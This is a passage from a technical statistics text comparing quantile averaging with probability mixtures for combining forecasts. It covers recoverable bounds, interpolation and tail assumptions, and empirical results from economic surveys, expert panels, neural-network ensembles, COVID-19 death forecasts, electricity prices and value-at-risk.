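*Diachronic Sample Integration* (Zhao, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows the same sensitivity in a method that pools simulated outcomes from several saved versions of a model. In the paper's approximation, the models' contribution to the squared quantile error equals the squared probability error divided by the squared true density. The same probability error therefore produces ten times the quantile error where the density is a tenth as high.

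When two normal components with an SD of 1 and means of −3 and 3 have equal weights, the averaged median and the mixture's median are both zero. Raising the lower component's weight to 55% moves the averaged median to −0.3 but the mixture's median to −1.66. The mixture's density is only 0.004 near zero, so its median must move a long way to offset the change in weights.

The formula gives a gap of zero in this case, but the exact gap is −1.36. The formula uses only each component's density at its own median, which is 0.4 for both, and the slope there, which is zero. It doesn't account for the density between the medians, which is a hundred times lower. Adding higher-order terms doesn't reliably fix this, because the distances are too large for an expansion around the component quantiles. The only safe approach is to calculate the mixture's quantile directly.

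### Comparing the disagreement with the components' widths

A practitioner can judge how well the averaged quantile approximates the mixture's quantile at a given level by comparing s, the SD of the component quantiles at that level, with σ, the typical SD of the component forecasts. For roughly normal forecasts, σ is the width of the 90% interval divided by 3.29. If the forecasts have similar widths, the two quantiles differ by about 0.8 s²/σ at the 95% level, and the mixture's probability below the averaged quantile is about 8.5 (s/σ)² percentage points less than 95%.

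When s is a quarter of σ, the shortfall is about half a percentage point, which few users would notice. When s is half of σ, the shortfall is about two points, and the formula can still correct most of the error. When s equals σ, the shortfall is about eight points and the formula overstates the gap by more than a quarter, so for s this large or larger, it is better to calculate the mixture's quantile directly. For two equally weighted forecasts, s is half the distance between their quantiles, so s is half of σ when that distance is about 30% of the width of the 90% interval.

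Suppose that five equally weighted forecasters give 95% quantiles of 220, 228, 235, 240 and 252 cases, and that their 90% intervals are all about 130 wide. The averaged quantile is 235, s is 10.8 and σ is 39.5. Since s is just over a quarter of σ, the gap should be small, and the formula gives 2.4 cases. The mixture's 95% quantile is therefore about 237. Even if the forecasts are far from normal, that quantile must lie between 220 and 252.

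If the widths differ a lot, the comparison should use the narrowest forecast with substantial weight, because the expansion fails first for that component. The check also needs repeating at each quantile level, since forecasts that agree on the median may disagree in the tails. When forecasters publish only a few quantiles, a closer estimate of the mixture's quantile requires assumptions about the rest of their distributions.

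## What can be recovered when only a few quantiles are reported

A user who wants the mixture's quantiles but has only a few quantiles from each forecaster can either average them or rebuild the mixture. Averaging misses the mixture's quantiles by the amounts worked out in the previous section, and would do so even if the user knew the full distributions. Rebuilding the mixture avoids that error, but the user has to guess each forecaster's distribution between and beyond the reported quantiles, and wrong guesses add another error.

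A user who wants the quantile average itself makes neither error at a level that every component reports. The average of 83.6 and 111.8 is 97.7, regardless of the rest of the two distributions. Cooke objects to quantile averaging but grants that people often use it to summarise data without adding assumptions. Granger's regression also needs only the reported values.

An averaged quantile can be computed directly only at levels that every forecaster reports. If forecasters give only their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, computing the averaged 75% quantile requires an assumption about each forecaster's distribution. Without that assumption, the user knows only that this quantile lies between the averaged median and the averaged 95% quantile, which are 110 and 122.3 in the running example.

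### Limits that need no assumptions

Suppose that the two forecasters in the running example publish only their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which are 83.6, 100 and 116.4 for component 1 and 111.8, 120 and 128.2 for component 2. Even a user who doesn't know that the distributions are normal knows that a cumulative distribution function never falls. Between two reported quantiles, F_i(x) therefore lies between their levels. Averaging these limits gives limits on the mixture:

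| Count | F_1 | F_2 | Mixture, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 83.6 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 |
| 83.6 to 100 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.025 to 0.275 |
| 100 to 111.8 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 111.8 to 116.4 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.275 to 0.725 |
| 116.4 to 120 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 120 to 128.2 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.725 to 0.975 |
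| Above 128.2 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 |

The mixture's median must lie between 111.8 and 116.4. At any count below 111.8, F_1 is under 0.95 and F_2 is under 0.05, so their average is under 0.5. At 116.4, F_1 is 0.95 and F_2 is already over 0.05, so their average is over 0.5. The same reasoning puts the mixture's 5% quantile between 83.6 and 100, and its 95% quantile between 120 and 128.2.

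The averaged 5% and 95% quantiles, 97.7 and 122.3, fall within these limits, so the mixture could have them too. The averaged median of 110 falls outside its limits, so no two distributions with the reported quantiles have an equally weighted mixture with that median. The limits are much less informative about how much of the mixture's probability the averaged interval contains. It could be anywhere from 45% to 95%, and the true figure is 63%.

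These limits can't be tightened without further assumptions. The mixture's 5% quantile would be close to 83.6 if component 1 put nearly 45% of its probability just above that count. The three reported quantiles allow this, though few forecasters would intend it.

Reporting more levels tightens the limits:

| Levels reported | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50%, 95% | 83.6 to 100 | 111.8 to 116.4 | 120 to 128.2 |
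| The same plus 25% and 75% | 83.6 to 93.3 | 111.8 to 116.4 | 123.4 to 128.2 |
| 1%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90%, 99% | 76.7 to 87.2 | 112.8 to 113.6 | 126.4 to 131.6 |
| The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's 23 levels | 83.6 to 87.2 | 112.8 to 113.6 | 126.4 to 128.2 |
| Full distributions | 87.2 | 113.3 | 126.5 |

With five levels, the user can rule out the averaged 5% and 95% quantiles as well as the averaged median. But the two extra levels don't help locate the mixture's median, because it falls where the upper end of one forecast overlaps the lower end of the other, and the 10% and 90% quantiles matter most there. The seven levels in the third row, which Shandross and colleagues use to illustrate the same pair of forecasts, therefore locate the median as closely as the Hub's 23 do.

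At any count, the upper and lower limits on the mixture's cumulative probability differ by the weighted average of the gaps between neighbouring levels. With levels five percentage points apart, the user knows that probability to within five points. Where the density is low, even limits this close can leave a quantile of the mixture uncertain over a wide range of outcomes. In the previous section's two-peaked mixture, with equal weights and means of −3 and 3, the Hub's 23 levels determine the cumulative probability near zero to within one point, but the median could be anywhere between −0.67 and 0.67.

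Hall and Mitchell (2004), in *Density Forecast Combination*, remark that combining quantiles, as Granger proposed, loses information that combining whole densities would keep, and that the loss disappears only as the number of quantiles goes to infinity. This is true if the distributions could have any shape. But if the user knows that they are normal, two quantiles from each forecaster are enough to recover them completely. The practical loss therefore depends on both the number of quantiles and what the user can safely assume about the shape.

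### Filling in between the points

The simplest assumption is that the density is flat between neighbouring quantiles, which is equivalent to joining the reported points of each cumulative distribution function with straight lines. In the running example, with three quantiles per forecaster and normal tails outside them, the rebuilt mixture has a 5% quantile of 85.4 instead of 87.2, a 95% quantile of 127.4 instead of 126.5, and the correct median of 113.3. Both outer quantiles are too far out because a normal density rises towards its peak, and flattening it moves probability outwards. The median is correct only because the errors for the two components cancel.

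The rebuilt mixture is crude, but it is far closer to the exact mixture than the averaged quantiles are. They miss the exact mixture's 5% quantile by 10.5 and its 95% quantile by 4.2. But when few levels are reported and the forecasters nearly agree, averaging the quantiles approximates the mixture better than rebuilding it with straight lines. If both SDs are 10 and the means are 97.5 and 102.5, the averaged 95% quantile is about 0.5 below the mixture's, while the straight-line value is about 0.9 above it. With the Hub's 23 levels, straight lines reproduce all three of the mixture's quantiles in the running example to within 0.1.

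A monotone spline replaces the straight lines with a smooth curve that passes through the reported points and never falls. It assumes that the density changes gradually, and it estimates the curvature from the neighbouring points. Three points may not show any curvature. For example, component 1's points (83.6, 0.05), (100, 0.5) and (116.4, 0.95) lie on a straight line, so a spline that takes its slopes from these points alone is that line. Adding the 25% and 75% quantiles reveals a little curvature. The mixture's 5% quantile is then 86.0 with straight lines and 86.2 with a common spline whose slope at each inner point is the average of the slopes on either side. A spline can also smooth away a real gap or jump between two reported quantiles.

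Fitting a parametric family, such as the normal distributions, requires the strongest assumption and gives the best result if that assumption is right. In the running example it recovers the mixture exactly. But it can fit a skewed forecast badly. Suppose the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 50, 60 and 90. A normal distribution that matches the 5% and 95% quantiles has a median of 70, not 60. A lognormal distribution shifted upwards by 45 matches all three, but it also implies that a count below 45 is impossible, which the forecaster never claimed.

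Cooke's own method, from 1991, picks the minimum-information distribution, which is the one with the reported quantiles that departs least from a background distribution on a range the user chooses. If the background is uniform, the density is flat between neighbouring quantiles, as it is when straight lines join the points of the cumulative distribution function, and from the outermost quantiles to the ends of the range. If the range extends beyond the lowest and highest reported quantiles by 10% of the distance between them, it runs from 79.1 to 132.7, and the mixture's 5% and 95% quantiles are 85.0 and 127.6.

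The method adds no unsupported detail between the points, but the choice of range can greatly affect the result. If the background ran from 0 to 1,000, component 1's top 5% would be spread evenly between 116.4 and 1,000, raising its mean from about 100 to 120. When the range depends on everyone's quantiles, adding one extreme forecaster also changes the distributions assigned to all the others.

### How epidemic forecasting projects rebuild the mixture

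The package hubEnsembles, software for epidemic forecasting hubs, can produce a mixture from reported quantiles. According to its manual, *Package {hubEnsembles}*, it estimates each component's full cumulative distribution function, draws a sample from each estimate, and computes the combined quantiles from the pooled samples. Each sample contains 10,000 values by default. The package spreads these values systematically over the probability levels instead of drawing them independently, which reduces random error.

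A companion package, *distfromq*, handles the first two steps. Its documentation describes a monotone cubic spline for the interior. Finding quantiles from a spline can be numerically unstable, so the package evaluates the curve at a grid of extra points between each pair of quantiles and joins those points with straight lines, which makes the resulting density a series of small steps.

For each tail, the package assumes a location-scale family and fits it to the two outermost quantiles. Let τ_1 and τ_2 be their levels, and let z(τ) be the quantile of the family's standard member. The scale b and location a are

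b = (Q_i(τ_2) − Q_i(τ_1)) / (z(τ_2) − z(τ_1))

a = Q_i(τ_2) − b z(τ_2)

The fitted tail therefore passes through both quantiles and contains exactly the remaining probability. The two tails belong to the same family but can have different locations and scales. Normal tails are the default, but the user can choose Cauchy tails, which are much heavier, or lognormal tails, which the package fits to the logarithms of the quantiles.

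A scale estimated from two neighbouring quantiles is sensitive to rounding. Component 1's 97.5% and 99% quantiles are 119.6 and 123.3, which give a scale of 10. If the forecaster rounds them to 120 and 123, the estimate falls to 8.2.

Forecasts of small counts often have the same value at several quantile levels, and the package treats this as a lump of probability at that value. In one of its examples, the quantile is 3 at every level from 30% to 70%, so the package gives 3 a probability of 40%. This is the minimum consistent with the reported quantiles. The true probability could be as high as 60%, because the 20% quantile is 2 and the 80% quantile is 8.

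Shandross and colleagues built mixtures of influenza forecasts over two seasons, using 23 quantiles per forecast, once with normal tails and once with lognormal tails. The average weighted interval scores were 34.393 and 34.394, and the coverage of the 50% and 95% intervals was the same to three decimal places. The choice of tail rule could have little effect because, above a component's 99% quantile, any two rules can differ by at most one percentage point in its cumulative probability. The comparison doesn't measure the error of either version, because the forecasters' full distributions were not available.

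In *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) combined long-range COVID-19 projections for Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain. Each model supplied up to 100 simulated epidemics, which come closer to a full distribution than a few quantiles do. The team pooled the simulations to get the mixture, then rebuilt it from 23 quantiles per model, using straight lines between quantiles. The two results were almost identical.

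They also took the median of the models' quantiles at each level, which is similar to quantile averaging. For weekly cases in Spain, the upper end of the median's 98% interval averaged 173 per 100,000 people, compared with 1,016 for the pooled simulations. The mixture rebuilt from quantiles kept the long upper tail, so this difference came from how the forecasts were combined, not from the reporting format. With only three models, the median doesn't depend on how high the highest quantile is, so the mean of the quantiles would have been higher than 173.

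The test gives reassuring evidence about the interior of the distribution but weaker evidence about the tails. With 100 simulations, a model's 99% quantile depends on the one or two largest values, so the pooled simulations are themselves only a rough guide to the tails the model implies.

Weekly quantiles lose information about how one week relates to another. If the counts in two weeks are jointly normal, each with a mean of 100 and an SD of 10, the 95% quantile of their total is 223 if the weeks are independent and 233 if they are perfectly correlated. The weekly quantiles are the same in both cases, so no choice of spline or tail rule can recover the difference. Sherratt and colleagues used the simulations to estimate the size and timing of peaks, and found that 10% of the simulated epidemics had a larger total than the previous year. They could not have done this meaningfully from weekly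 quantiles.

### Beyond the outermost quantiles

More levels between 5% and 95% narrow the limits on the middle of the distribution but give no information about the tails. Above a forecaster's highest reported quantile, the user knows only how much probability remains. In the running example, with three quantiles per forecaster, the mixture's 99% quantile must be at least 128.2 but has no upper limit.

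Many familiar distributions pass through component 1's three quantiles, 83.6, 100 and 116.4, and they differ greatly beyond them:

| Shape | 75% quantile | 99% quantile | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 106.7 | 123.3 | 10.0 |
| Double exponential | 105.0 | 127.9 | 10.1 |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 105.3 | 131.7 | 12.1 |
| Cauchy | 102.6 | 182.9 | Undefined |

The assumption about the tails affects the combined 99% quantile far more than the choice between averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities. If both components have normal shapes, averaging quantiles gives 127.4 and averaging probabilities gives 130.4. If both have Cauchy shapes, the values are 172.2 and 170.4.

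An example in *distfromq* shows the same problem for skewed forecasts. It rebuilds a lognormal distribution with a median of 54.6 from its nine deciles (the quantiles at 10%, 20%, ..., 90%). Lognormal tails recover the true 1% and 99% quantiles, which are 17 and 175. The formulas for normal tails give 12 and 152, and those for Cauchy tails give −91 and 449. Case counts cannot be negative, so the default normal tails, which also extend below zero, need checking when counts are low.

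Far enough into the tail, a mixture's quantiles depend mostly on its heaviest-tailed component, so the tail that the user assigns to that component matters most. If the component has weight w and the others contribute almost nothing at that point, the mixture's quantile at level 1 − p is approximately the component's quantile at level 1 − p/w. For two equally weighted normal forecasts with a mean of 100 and SDs of 5 and 10, the mixture's 99% quantile is about 120.5, the wider forecast's 98% quantile. If neither forecaster reports a quantile above the 95% level, this number depends almost entirely on the tail that the user assigns to the wider forecast.

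The same formula can help in large groups. If one of ten equally weighted forecasts is far wider than the rest, the mixture's 99% quantile is roughly that forecast's 90% quantile, which the forecaster has probably reported. But the reports may not show which component dominates further into the tail. In the running example with normal tails, component 2 gives a higher probability of exceeding any given count up to 140, although component 1 is the wider forecast. A forecast with narrow published intervals can also have a heavy tail beyond them.

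The reported quantiles don't determine the mean or the variance either. Moving 1% of component 1's probability from a count of 125 to 10,125 leaves all three quantiles unchanged but raises the mean by 100. If the count is known to lie between 0 and 1,000, component 1's mean must lie between 88 and 152. Without a known maximum, the two combinations still have the same mean in theory, but the user can't calculate it. The user must also choose the tails before splitting the mixture's variance into reported uncertainty and disagreement.

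Outcomes beyond the outermost quantiles are common enough to matter. Bracher and colleagues note that a perfectly calibrated forecaster who publishes 98% intervals for more than 50 US states and territories should expect about one outcome outside them every week. Asking for more extreme quantiles would help, but forecasters may be uncomfortable supplying them, and the distribution beyond them would still be unknown.

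### Scoring a forecast from a few quantiles

The WIS requires no guesses about the tails because it averages the pinball loss over only the reported levels, whereas the CRPS averages it over all levels. Bracher and colleagues show that the WIS approaches the CRPS when there are many levels spaced evenly across the whole range.

The WIS approximates the CRPS well when it uses many evenly spaced quantile levels. For a count of 110, component 1 has a CRPS of 6.0 but a three-level WIS of 4.4. Adding the 25% and 75% levels raises the WIS to 5.3, and using 99 evenly spaced levels from 1% to 99% raises it to 6.1. Organisers of the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition averaged the pinball loss over these 99 levels, which gives half the WIS.

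The Hub's 23 levels also give 5.3, which is no closer to the CRPS than the result from five levels in this case. The levels are five percentage points apart from 5% to 95%, with four extra levels at 1%, 2.5%, 97.5% and 99%. The pinball losses at these extra levels are small, and they lower the plain average because it counts each of them as much as a loss near the median. Bracher and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting puts slightly more weight on the tails than the CRPS does. Fakoor and colleagues observe that ignoring the spacing changes only the scale of the score if the levels are evenly spaced. For uneven levels, one can weight each loss by half the distance between the levels on either side of it, using 0 and 1 as the missing neighbours at the ends. With these weights, the Hub's levels give 6.0.

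The discrepancy hardly affects comparisons between forecasts scored at the same levels. When Bracher and colleagues scored 26 influenza models from the 2016–2017 season at the Hub's levels, the average WIS and CRPS agreed almost perfectly. Scores from projects that use different levels are not directly comparable, because the same forecast can score 4.4 or 5.3 on the same outcome depending on the levels.

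When the two combinations are compared by WIS, the quantile average is scored on its exact values, but the mixture is scored on quantiles reconstructed from the reported ones, so its score includes any error from the interpolation and the tails. This error is usually small with 23 levels, but with three, a poor score could reflect the reconstruction as much as the mixture itself.

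## Which average has predicted better

Neither average has predicted better in every comparison, and which one does better depends on the forecasters, the quantity being forecast and the scoring rule. The two have the same mean and differ only in width and shape, so their scores are usually within a few percent of each other. Most of the studies weight all forecasters equally.

### Surveys of economic forecasters

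In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler tested their case for quantile averaging by combining forecasts of output growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average outperformed the mixture both when the mixture was underconfident and when it was overconfident. The quantile average is narrower, so the first result is expected, but the second is surprising because narrowing an overconfident forecast normally makes it worse. Since the two averages have the same mean, the gain must have come from the quantile average's shape.

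Taylor and Meng repeated the comparison with data up to 2023 and added the European Central Bank's survey. Both surveys collect probabilities for fixed ranges, so here it is the quantile average that depends most on filling in the curves. The CRPS is in percentage points:

| Series | Quarters of data | Median number of forecasters | CRPS of mixture | CRPS of quantile average | Gain from averaging quantiles |
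|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US growth | 168 | 32 | 0.380 | 0.381 | −0.2% |
| US inflation | 221 | 34 | 0.364 | 0.359 | 1.4% |
| Euro-area growth | 100 | 51 | 0.804 | 0.814 | −1.3% |
| Euro-area inflation | 100 | about 51 | 0.669 | 0.679 | −1.6% |
| Euro-area unemployment | 100 | about 51 | 0.226 | 0.232 | −2.9% |

The quantile average kept its lead on US inflation but not on US growth, where the two averages were practically tied. There is also less evidence than the number of quarters suggests, because each forecast is for a calendar year and four quarterly forecasts share one outcome. Taylor and Meng did not score the first three years, which leaves only 22 annual outcomes for each euro-area series.

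They also tried averaging along slanted lines, at an angle between 0° (quantile averaging) and 90° (the mixture). For euro-area growth and inflation, 90° had the best past score at almost every date, so the mixture's lead there did not come from a few unusual years.

Busetti compared quantile averaging and the mixture with a third method, the logarithmic pool, which multiplies the components' densities. In simulations, the properties of quantile averaging fell between those of the other two. The widths follow the same order in the running example, where the forecasts have means of 100 and 120 and SDs of 10 and 5. With equal weights, the SD is 6.3 for the logarithmic pool, 7.5 for the quantile average and 12.7 for the mixture. The logarithmic pool is normal with a mean of 116 because, unlike the other two methods, it moves the mean towards the more confident forecaster.

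A small example shows why quantile averaging did well in the simulations with biased components. Suppose two forecasters report the correct SD of 10, but one is always 10 too high and the other 10 too low. Their quantile average is exactly right, while their mixture has an SD of 14.1.

Busetti applied the methods to forecasts of Italian output and, in the 2017 journal version, inflation. According to Taylor and Meng, quantile averaging was more accurate than the mixture for both quarterly growth and inflation. However, the weights were not equal but based on the components' logarithmic scores, and Busetti found that the choice of weights mattered for every method.

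### Panels of experts

The strongest evidence against quantile averaging comes from Cooke, who compared the methods on 49 studies with 530 experts. Each study had 4 to 48 experts and 7 to 21 questions whose answers the analysts knew, with 580 questions in all.

Cooke measures calibration with a statistical test. If a forecaster gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, 5% of the answers should fall below the lowest value, 45% between the lowest value and the median, 45% between the median and the highest value, and 5% above the highest value. The test gives a p-value, the probability that a calibrated forecaster would do at least as badly by chance. Cooke also scores informativeness, which is higher when a forecast concentrates its probability in a small part of the plausible range.

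| | Mixture | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with a p-value below 5% | 2 | 28 |
| Studies with a p-value below 0.1% | 1 | 15 |
| Mean p-value | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Mean informativeness | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| Mean of p-value times informativeness | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The quantile average was about twice as informative as the mixture but failed the calibration test in more than half the studies. The two methods had almost equal mean scores on Cooke's combined score, the product of the two measures. The mixture scored higher in 33 studies and the quantile average in 15, with one too close to call. The quantile average's scores tended to be either very high or practically zero.

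With so few questions, the test detects narrow intervals much more easily than wide ones. With ten questions and three quantiles per question, five answers outside the 90% intervals give a p-value of at most 0.014, so the forecast fails at the 5% level. But if the intervals are so wide that all ten answers fall inside, five on each side of the median, the p-value is 0.55. Even with 21 questions, the most in any of the studies, it would be 0.21. The fact that the mixture failed only twice is therefore weak evidence that its width was right. The quantile average's 28 failures are much stronger evidence that it was overconfident or badly centred.

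Only 140 of the 530 experts (26%) passed the same test at the 5% level. Experts rarely fail this test for giving intervals that are too wide, so most of the others must have given intervals that missed the true value too often or medians that were consistently too high or too low. Quantile averaging keeps the experts' average interval width, so it had little chance of correcting intervals that were too narrow.

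To compute the mixture, Cooke also had to fill in the distributions between and beyond the experts' quantiles. As in the running example, assuming flat densities tends to move the mixture's outer quantiles further apart. This would have improved its result on the calibration test but made it less informative.

The equal-weight average of the experts' medians was also less accurate than the mixture's median, with a geometric mean error of 63% of the true value, compared with 43%. The arithmetic mean errors were 1,472 times the true value for the averaged medians and 3.8 times for the mixture's median, because a few enormous errors dominated them. When experts' answers differ by orders of magnitude, one very high median can determine the average but barely changes the mixture's median.

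Nothing about a panel reliably predicted whether quantile averaging would fail. The quantile average's p-value had rank correlations of only −0.09 with the number of experts and −0.25 with the informativeness of the most confident expert. Cooke compares two panels whose experts were about equally informative and often gave intervals that did not overlap. The quantile average had a p-value of 0.45 on the panel about intelligence and earnings, but about 2 in 10 billion on the panel about oil, where the mixture's was 0.88. The results differed because of where the true answers fell, which nobody could have known from the forecasts alone.

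### Neural networks trained on the same data

Schulz and Lerch tested both averages on deep ensembles, whose networks differ only by chance. They used three types of network: one produces a distribution of a fixed shape, one a flexible quantile curve and one a histogram. In their simulations they combined 2 to 40 networks, trained on 6,000 cases and tested on 10,000, and repeated everything 50 times. They report skill on a scale where the average single network scores 0% and the true distribution scores 100%.

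In the first simulation, the noise was normal and the networks that produce normal distributions were close to calibrated. Quantile averaging raised their skill by up to 12.5%, while the mixture raised it by at most 2.5%. Quantile averaging also had the better CRPS for the flexible curves, whose intervals were slightly too wide, although the mixture's coverage was closer to the stated level. The two averages did equally well for the histogram networks, which were clearly underconfident.

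The second simulation had skewed noise, which the networks restricted to normal distributions could not match. For these networks, the mixture predicted better than the quantile average, even though its intervals were the widest and their coverage was further from the stated level. This is probably because averaging the quantiles of normal distributions always gives another normal distribution, whereas a mixture of them can be skewed. The two averages tied for the flexible curves, and quantile averaging predicted better for the histograms, which were again strongly underconfident.

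Schulz and Lerch forecast wind gusts in Germany up to 18 hours ahead. They trained 100 networks of each of three types and drew sets of 2 to 40 to combine. Quantile averaging beat the mixture for all three types. The mixture improved on the average network's CRPS by up to 1.6% for the normal-type and flexible networks. Most of the benefit of combining came from the first ten networks, and going beyond 20 added little.

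The scoring may have exaggerated the mixture's deficit, because Schulz and Lerch scored the mixture on 1,000 random draws for two of the three network types. Without a correction, scoring a forecast on a random sample of that size raises its expected CRPS by about 0.1%. This hardly matters for the wind gusts, but in the first simulation skill is measured as a share of the gap between the scores of the average network and the true distribution. If that gap were 1% of the score, the sampling error would lower the mixture's skill by ten percentage points. The histogram networks don't have this problem, because averaging their bin probabilities gives the mixture exactly. For them, quantile averaging scored better than the mixture on the wind gusts and in one of the two simulations.

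### Deaths from COVID-19

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub began by averaging its teams' quantiles. In mid-July 2020 it switched to the median of the teams' quantiles at each level, and after mid-November 2021 it used a weighted average. Taylor and Meng compared the three unweighted methods on forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead. The data cover the United States as a whole, the 50 states and the District of Columbia, over 74 weekly rounds of forecasts from August 2020 to January 2022. They used the teams that the Hub had accepted each week, after it had removed clearly unrealistic forecasts, and joined the 23 quantiles with straight lines to build the mixture. The score is the WIS, in deaths:

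| | United States | 17 states with most deaths | Middle 17 | 17 with fewest | All 52 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 949.1 | 69.2 | 27.7 | 8.2 | 52.6 |
| Quantile average | 897.3 | 80.1 | 28.5 | 8.5 | 55.5 |
| Median of quantiles | 914.1 | 68.1 | 27.6 | 8.1 | 51.5 |

For the national total, the quantile average was 5.5% better than the mixture and slightly better than the median, but for the states it was the worst of the three. The national series makes up about a third of the overall mean because its numbers are large. Without it, the mean scores are 39.0 for the quantile average, 35.0 for the mixture and 34.6 for the median.

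Occasional extreme forecasts probably explain much of the quantile average's poor result in the states. Suppose nine of ten forecasters report a normal distribution with mean 100 and SD 10, the tenth reports one with mean 200 and SD 10, and the count turns out to be 100.

| | Median | 95% quantile | WIS at the Hub's 23 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 101 | 200 | 3.4 |
| Quantile average | 110 | 126 | 5.3 |
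| Median of quantiles | 100 | 116 | 2.1 |

The outlier moves every averaged quantile up by 10. In the mixture, it can shift the cumulative probability at any count by only a tenth, so most quantiles barely move, but those at or above the 90% level jump towards 200. The quantile average therefore scores better at the top few levels but worse overall. Taylor and Meng found this pattern across the 52 series in the Hub's data, where quantile averaging beat the mixture only at the extreme upper quantiles. On average, quantile averaging scored 5.0% worse than the mixture, but only 1.2% worse when they first dropped the teams with the highest and lowest means.

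These results support the Hub's change from the mean to the median, at least for state forecasts. But a single dissenting team has almost no effect on the median, which is a weakness when that team is right, as it may be when an epidemic changes direction.

An intermediate forecast, made by averaging along lines at 67.5° with no fitting to past data, also improved on the mixture, by 1.4% on average across the series compared with 1.9% for the median. Averaging at 22.5°, which is close to quantile averaging, did 1.6% worse than the mixture. Taylor and Meng compared only the combinations because no team had a complete record of eligible forecasts, so we cannot tell from their results whether the individual teams were overconfident.

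### Electricity prices and stock-market losses

Studies of electricity prices have had mixed results. Taylor and Meng cite two, from 2019 and 2020, in which the mixture was more accurate, and one from 2021 in which quantile averaging was more accurate because the mixture was too wide. They ran their own test on hourly prices from the Nordic market, with four years of daily forecasts for each of the 24 hours and up to four forecasting methods.

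The simplest method uses the distribution of prices at the same hour over the previous 28 days, and its CRPS was 2.67 euros per megawatt-hour. A regression on recent prices scored 1.82. With equal weights, the mixture of these two scored 1.87 and their quantile average 1.92, both worse than the regression alone. Adding a third method reduced the mixture's lead over the quantile average from 2.6% to 1.4%, and adding a fourth reduced it to 1.2%. With three methods, the mixture was significantly better at 7 of the 24 hours and the quantile average at none.

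The mixture may be ahead because some methods are better than others, even if all are calibrated. Suppose the outcome is normal with variance 1 around a mean that varies from day to day with variance 4. One forecaster knows each day's mean and has an expected CRPS of 0.56. The other knows only the long-run distribution, which has variance 5, and scores 1.26. Both are calibrated. Their mixture scores 0.74 and their quantile average 0.80, even though the mixture is more underconfident. The mixture keeps half its probability in the better forecaster's narrow, correctly placed distribution, whereas quantile averaging moves that distribution halfway towards the long-run mean and widens it.

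The largest recent comparison concerns financial risk. In *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, Taylor and Wang (2025) combined forecasts from up to 90 methods for six stock indices, including the S&P 500 and the FTSE 100. They forecast the 2.5% quantile of daily returns and the expected shortfall, the average return on days that fall below that quantile. The test period was 1,800 trading days ending in May 2022. Only 23 of the 90 methods supplied a full distribution. For the rest, they inferred one by fitting a flexible skewed distribution to the quantile and expected shortfall forecasts.

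The mixture has a small advantage over the quantile average, but it is not firmly established. With all 90 methods combined, the mixture's pinball loss was 16.2% below that of a simple historical benchmark, and the quantile average's was 16.0% below. The mixture also had the better mean rank among 20 methods, 6.7 against 9.7. It passed every calibration test on every index, while the quantile average failed three of 24. All three failures were in tests of how the exceedances were spread over time, not in the basic test of overall coverage. However, a separate procedure, which keeps every method that might plausibly be the best, kept the quantile average on all six indices by pinball loss but the mixture on only four.

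Which average did better also depended on the pool of methods and the length of the record. When Taylor and Wang estimated the individual methods from 900 days of data instead of 1,800, the mixture of 90 methods improved on the benchmark by 16.0%, averaged across five scores, and the quantile average improved on it by 15.0%. The two tied with 27 methods. The quantile average led by 15.7% to 15.4% with 14 methods, and the mixture led by 15.4% to 15.2% with six.

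The individual forecasts of losses were generally not extreme enough. Discarding the mildest forecasts and averaging the rest did about as well as the mixture when the pool had 90 methods and the estimation period was 1,800 days. Both combinations predict larger losses than the plain average does.

### Does overconfidence explain the winners?

A common explanation is that the mixture does better when the components are overconfident and disagree, and that quantile averaging does better when they are calibrated or underconfident. It fits about half of the results for which the state of the components, or of their mixture, is known:

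| Comparison | State of the components | Better average | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke, expert panels | Most failed the calibration test | Mixture, on calibration | Yes |
| Taylor and Wang, stock indices | Not extreme enough in the lower tail | Mixture, slightly | Yes |
| Schulz and Lerch, normal networks, normal noise | Close to calibrated | Quantile average | Yes |
| The same study, normal networks, skewed noise | Wrong shape | Mixture | No |
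| The same study, histogram networks, normal noise | Underconfident | Tie | Partly |
| The same study, histogram networks, skewed noise | Underconfident | Quantile average | Yes |
| Busetti, simulations with biased forecasts | Biased, far apart | Quantile average | No |
| Lichtendahl and colleagues, overconfident mixture | Combination already too narrow | Quantile average | No |

Busetti's result does not fit the explanation because the explanation assumes that disagreement always favours the mixture. In the example of two forecasters with opposite biases of 10, the forecasters disagree and both look overconfident, since their 90% intervals each contain only 74% of outcomes, but their quantile average is perfect.

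Comparing variances gives a more exact condition. Let V be the components' average variance, D their disagreement (the variance of their means), and E the expected squared error of the combined mean. The combined forecast should have a variance of E. The quantile average has a variance of about V if the components have similar shapes and SDs, and the mixture has a variance of V + D. The quantile average's variance is therefore closer to E if E is below V + D/2, and the mixture's is closer if E is above it.

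The components' squared errors average E + D and the variances they report average V, so their overconfidence can be measured as E + D − V. The mixture is closer to the right width than the quantile average only if this overconfidence is more than 1.5 times the disagreement, D. In the example with opposite biases, E, V and D are all 100. The overconfidence is therefore 100, below the threshold of 150, so the quantile average is closer to the right width.

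For a given amount of overconfidence, disagreement helps the mixture only up to a point. Suppose the components each report a variance of 1 and have squared errors of 2. If their disagreement is 0.5, the mixture has exactly the right variance. If it is 0.9, averaging cancels much of their error, and the quantile average's variance is much closer to the right one than the mixture's. Without outcomes, a user can measure the components' variance (V) and disagreement (D) but not their squared error (E), which is why the two expert panels looked so similar before Cooke compared them with the answers.

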